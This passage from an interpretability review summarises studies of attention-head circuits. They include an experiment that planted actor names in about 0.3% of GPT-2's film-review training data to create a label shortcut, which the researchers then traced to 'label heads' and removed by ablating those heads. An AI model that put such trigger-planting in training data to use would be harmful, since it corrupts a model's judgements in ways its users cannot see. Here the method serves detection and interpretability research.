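In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied models trained to reason through maths problems. Training on worked solutions steadily added heads to the circuits. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added heads and later dropped many of them. The role of these heads is less clear. Removing some of the new heads lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a 30-problem maths competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing some of the new heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%, and removing heads associated with trivia questions raised it to 50.0%.

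### A planted shortcut in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in the training data so that they would not have to find one. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative. Only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (about 0.3%) contained a planted name. The model learned to judge ordinary reviews fairly well, but a misleading name often overrode the rest of the text.

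Eshuijs and colleagues found the circuit using path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change reach only chosen later components. They patched in activations from a copy of the review with a random name in place of the planted one. The effect ran mainly through one head in the last layer and, to a lesser extent, through two in the layer before. They call these label heads. The first MLP processes the actor's name, and the label heads read the result and write a vector that favours one of the two labels.

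The heads use information from early in the text to set the label, even though they are in late layers. In GPT-2, the vector at each token can reflect only the text up to that point, so the information the heads read at the actor's name can't depend on anything the reviewer says afterwards.

This led to a way of scoring how much each token contributes, called head-based token attribution. The method first picks out the heads whose outputs clearly favour one label. The score of token *i* is then

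$$\sum_{h} A^{h}_{Ti}\; d\!\left(W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, x_i\right),$$

where *T* is the final position and *d* measures how far a vector pushes the answer towards "positive". Each term multiplies how much a head reads from the token by what it would write after reading it, so the score combines the QK and OV circuits. Suppose a head gives an actor's name a weight of 0.4 and the OV circuit's output for it has a *d* of −5. The name then scores −2. A word with a *d* of +5 but a weight of only 0.02 scores 0.1.

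The method needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME, a standard method that perturbs the input. In the main test model, it also separated planted names from random ones by a wider margin than LIME did. But it can give a high score to the wrong token, such as the full stop when a model gathers the meaning of a sentence there.

Switching off the label heads removed most of the shortcut's effect:

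| Review | Name in the review | Accuracy with all heads | Accuracy without label heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Actor planted in negative reviews | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Actor planted in positive reviews | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, though negative reviews still lost 11. Accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed, so the model must judge ordinary sentiment largely without these heads. Bhaskar and colleagues found less separation in BERT, where some of the shortcut's heads also served the intended rule.

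The actor-name study shows a shortcut circuit and a working alternative in the same trained model, but it doesn't show a shift from one to the other during training. The model's behaviour changed because the researchers switched heads off. Each planted name appeared with only one label, so the shortcut never gave the wrong label in training.

### Heads that matter without carrying the computation

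*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether the usual evidence justifies naming a head after the task it affects. The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. There were 25 prompts each for arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times.

One of Qwen's heads looked like a good candidate for doing clock arithmetic. Ablating the five-head group it leads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88 on clock problems and by at most 0.49 on other tasks. A simple classifier could read task information from the selected heads' activations. After an ablation, restoring the leading head's normal activations over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage.

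Quirke then copied this head's activations from a prompt that asked for addition into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. If the head carried the instruction to add, the answer should have moved towards the sum. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but the corresponding rise was 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The head therefore seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

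Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations and found no clean transfer of a computation. The controls included prompts with the same answer but different computations, and random changes of the same size. In Llama, restoring one head repaired all the damage on digit problems, but moving its activations to another prompt changed the relevant log-probability by only 0.001.

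A failed transfer could also mean that the method isn't sensitive enough. To check this, Quirke added a known task vector to Qwen prompts that didn't specify the task, and success rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a two-layer toy transformer, an added vector overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. However, this worked in only one of three training runs. The method can detect some transferable states, but it might miss one in the attention heads of a real model. The computation could also be spread over several heads or lie in the MLPs.

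The same standard applies to calling a head a shortcut head. Eshuijs and colleagues partly meet it. They took the circuit's activations from a review with a planted name and inserted them into the same review with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones. A stricter test would insert the activations into a different review and compare their effect with that of activations from another name that has no link to either label.

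### Why the methods are hard to apply to large models

In the parity puzzle, the designers choose the label. A language model learns to predict text, and nobody has specified how it should continue 1, 2, 3 when the numbers are also answers to sums. Researchers choose the intended rule when they write the test, and the training text may not favour it. They also can't easily calculate a spurious ratio, because they would have to find every place in the training text where both rules apply and check which one predicts the next token.

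Quantitative findings from small models may not carry over to language models, even if the same mechanisms exist in both. Grokking experiments, for example, differ from pretraining in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes through the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, finds no evidence yet that the quantitative conclusions of these experiments apply directly to large-scale pretraining.

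Redundancy makes it harder to judge the role of a single head. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads in OLMo-2 become easier to predict from one another during pretraining. Removing the main suppressing head from Pythia's name circuit left accuracy at 78% in the 160-million-parameter model and 99% in the billion-parameter one. Testing combinations of heads would help, but even single ablations take a lot of computation in large models. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much.

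Public checkpoints are often missing or too far apart to time a change precisely. In Pythia, the suppressing head came into use between two neighbouring checkpoints, so Dahiya and Blondin had to use a separately trained model, saved every 50 steps, to narrow down the timing. The open model families OLMo 3 and Apertus now provide intermediate checkpoints and training data at larger scales, so researchers can look for circuits behind these models' sudden changes of behaviour. Clamping a head throughout pretraining would still require training the model again.

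Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are the hardest to study, because without a candidate shortcut, researchers can't build an adversarial split or choose the second input for activation patching. Chan and colleagues tried many possible features before settling on three, and a regression can only detect the features it includes. Head-based token attribution could suggest candidates when the shortcut depends on particular words, such as an actor's name. It would be less useful for a preference for frequent countries, because that shortcut depends on a comparison between two names, so the model may choose a country in one question and reject it in the next.
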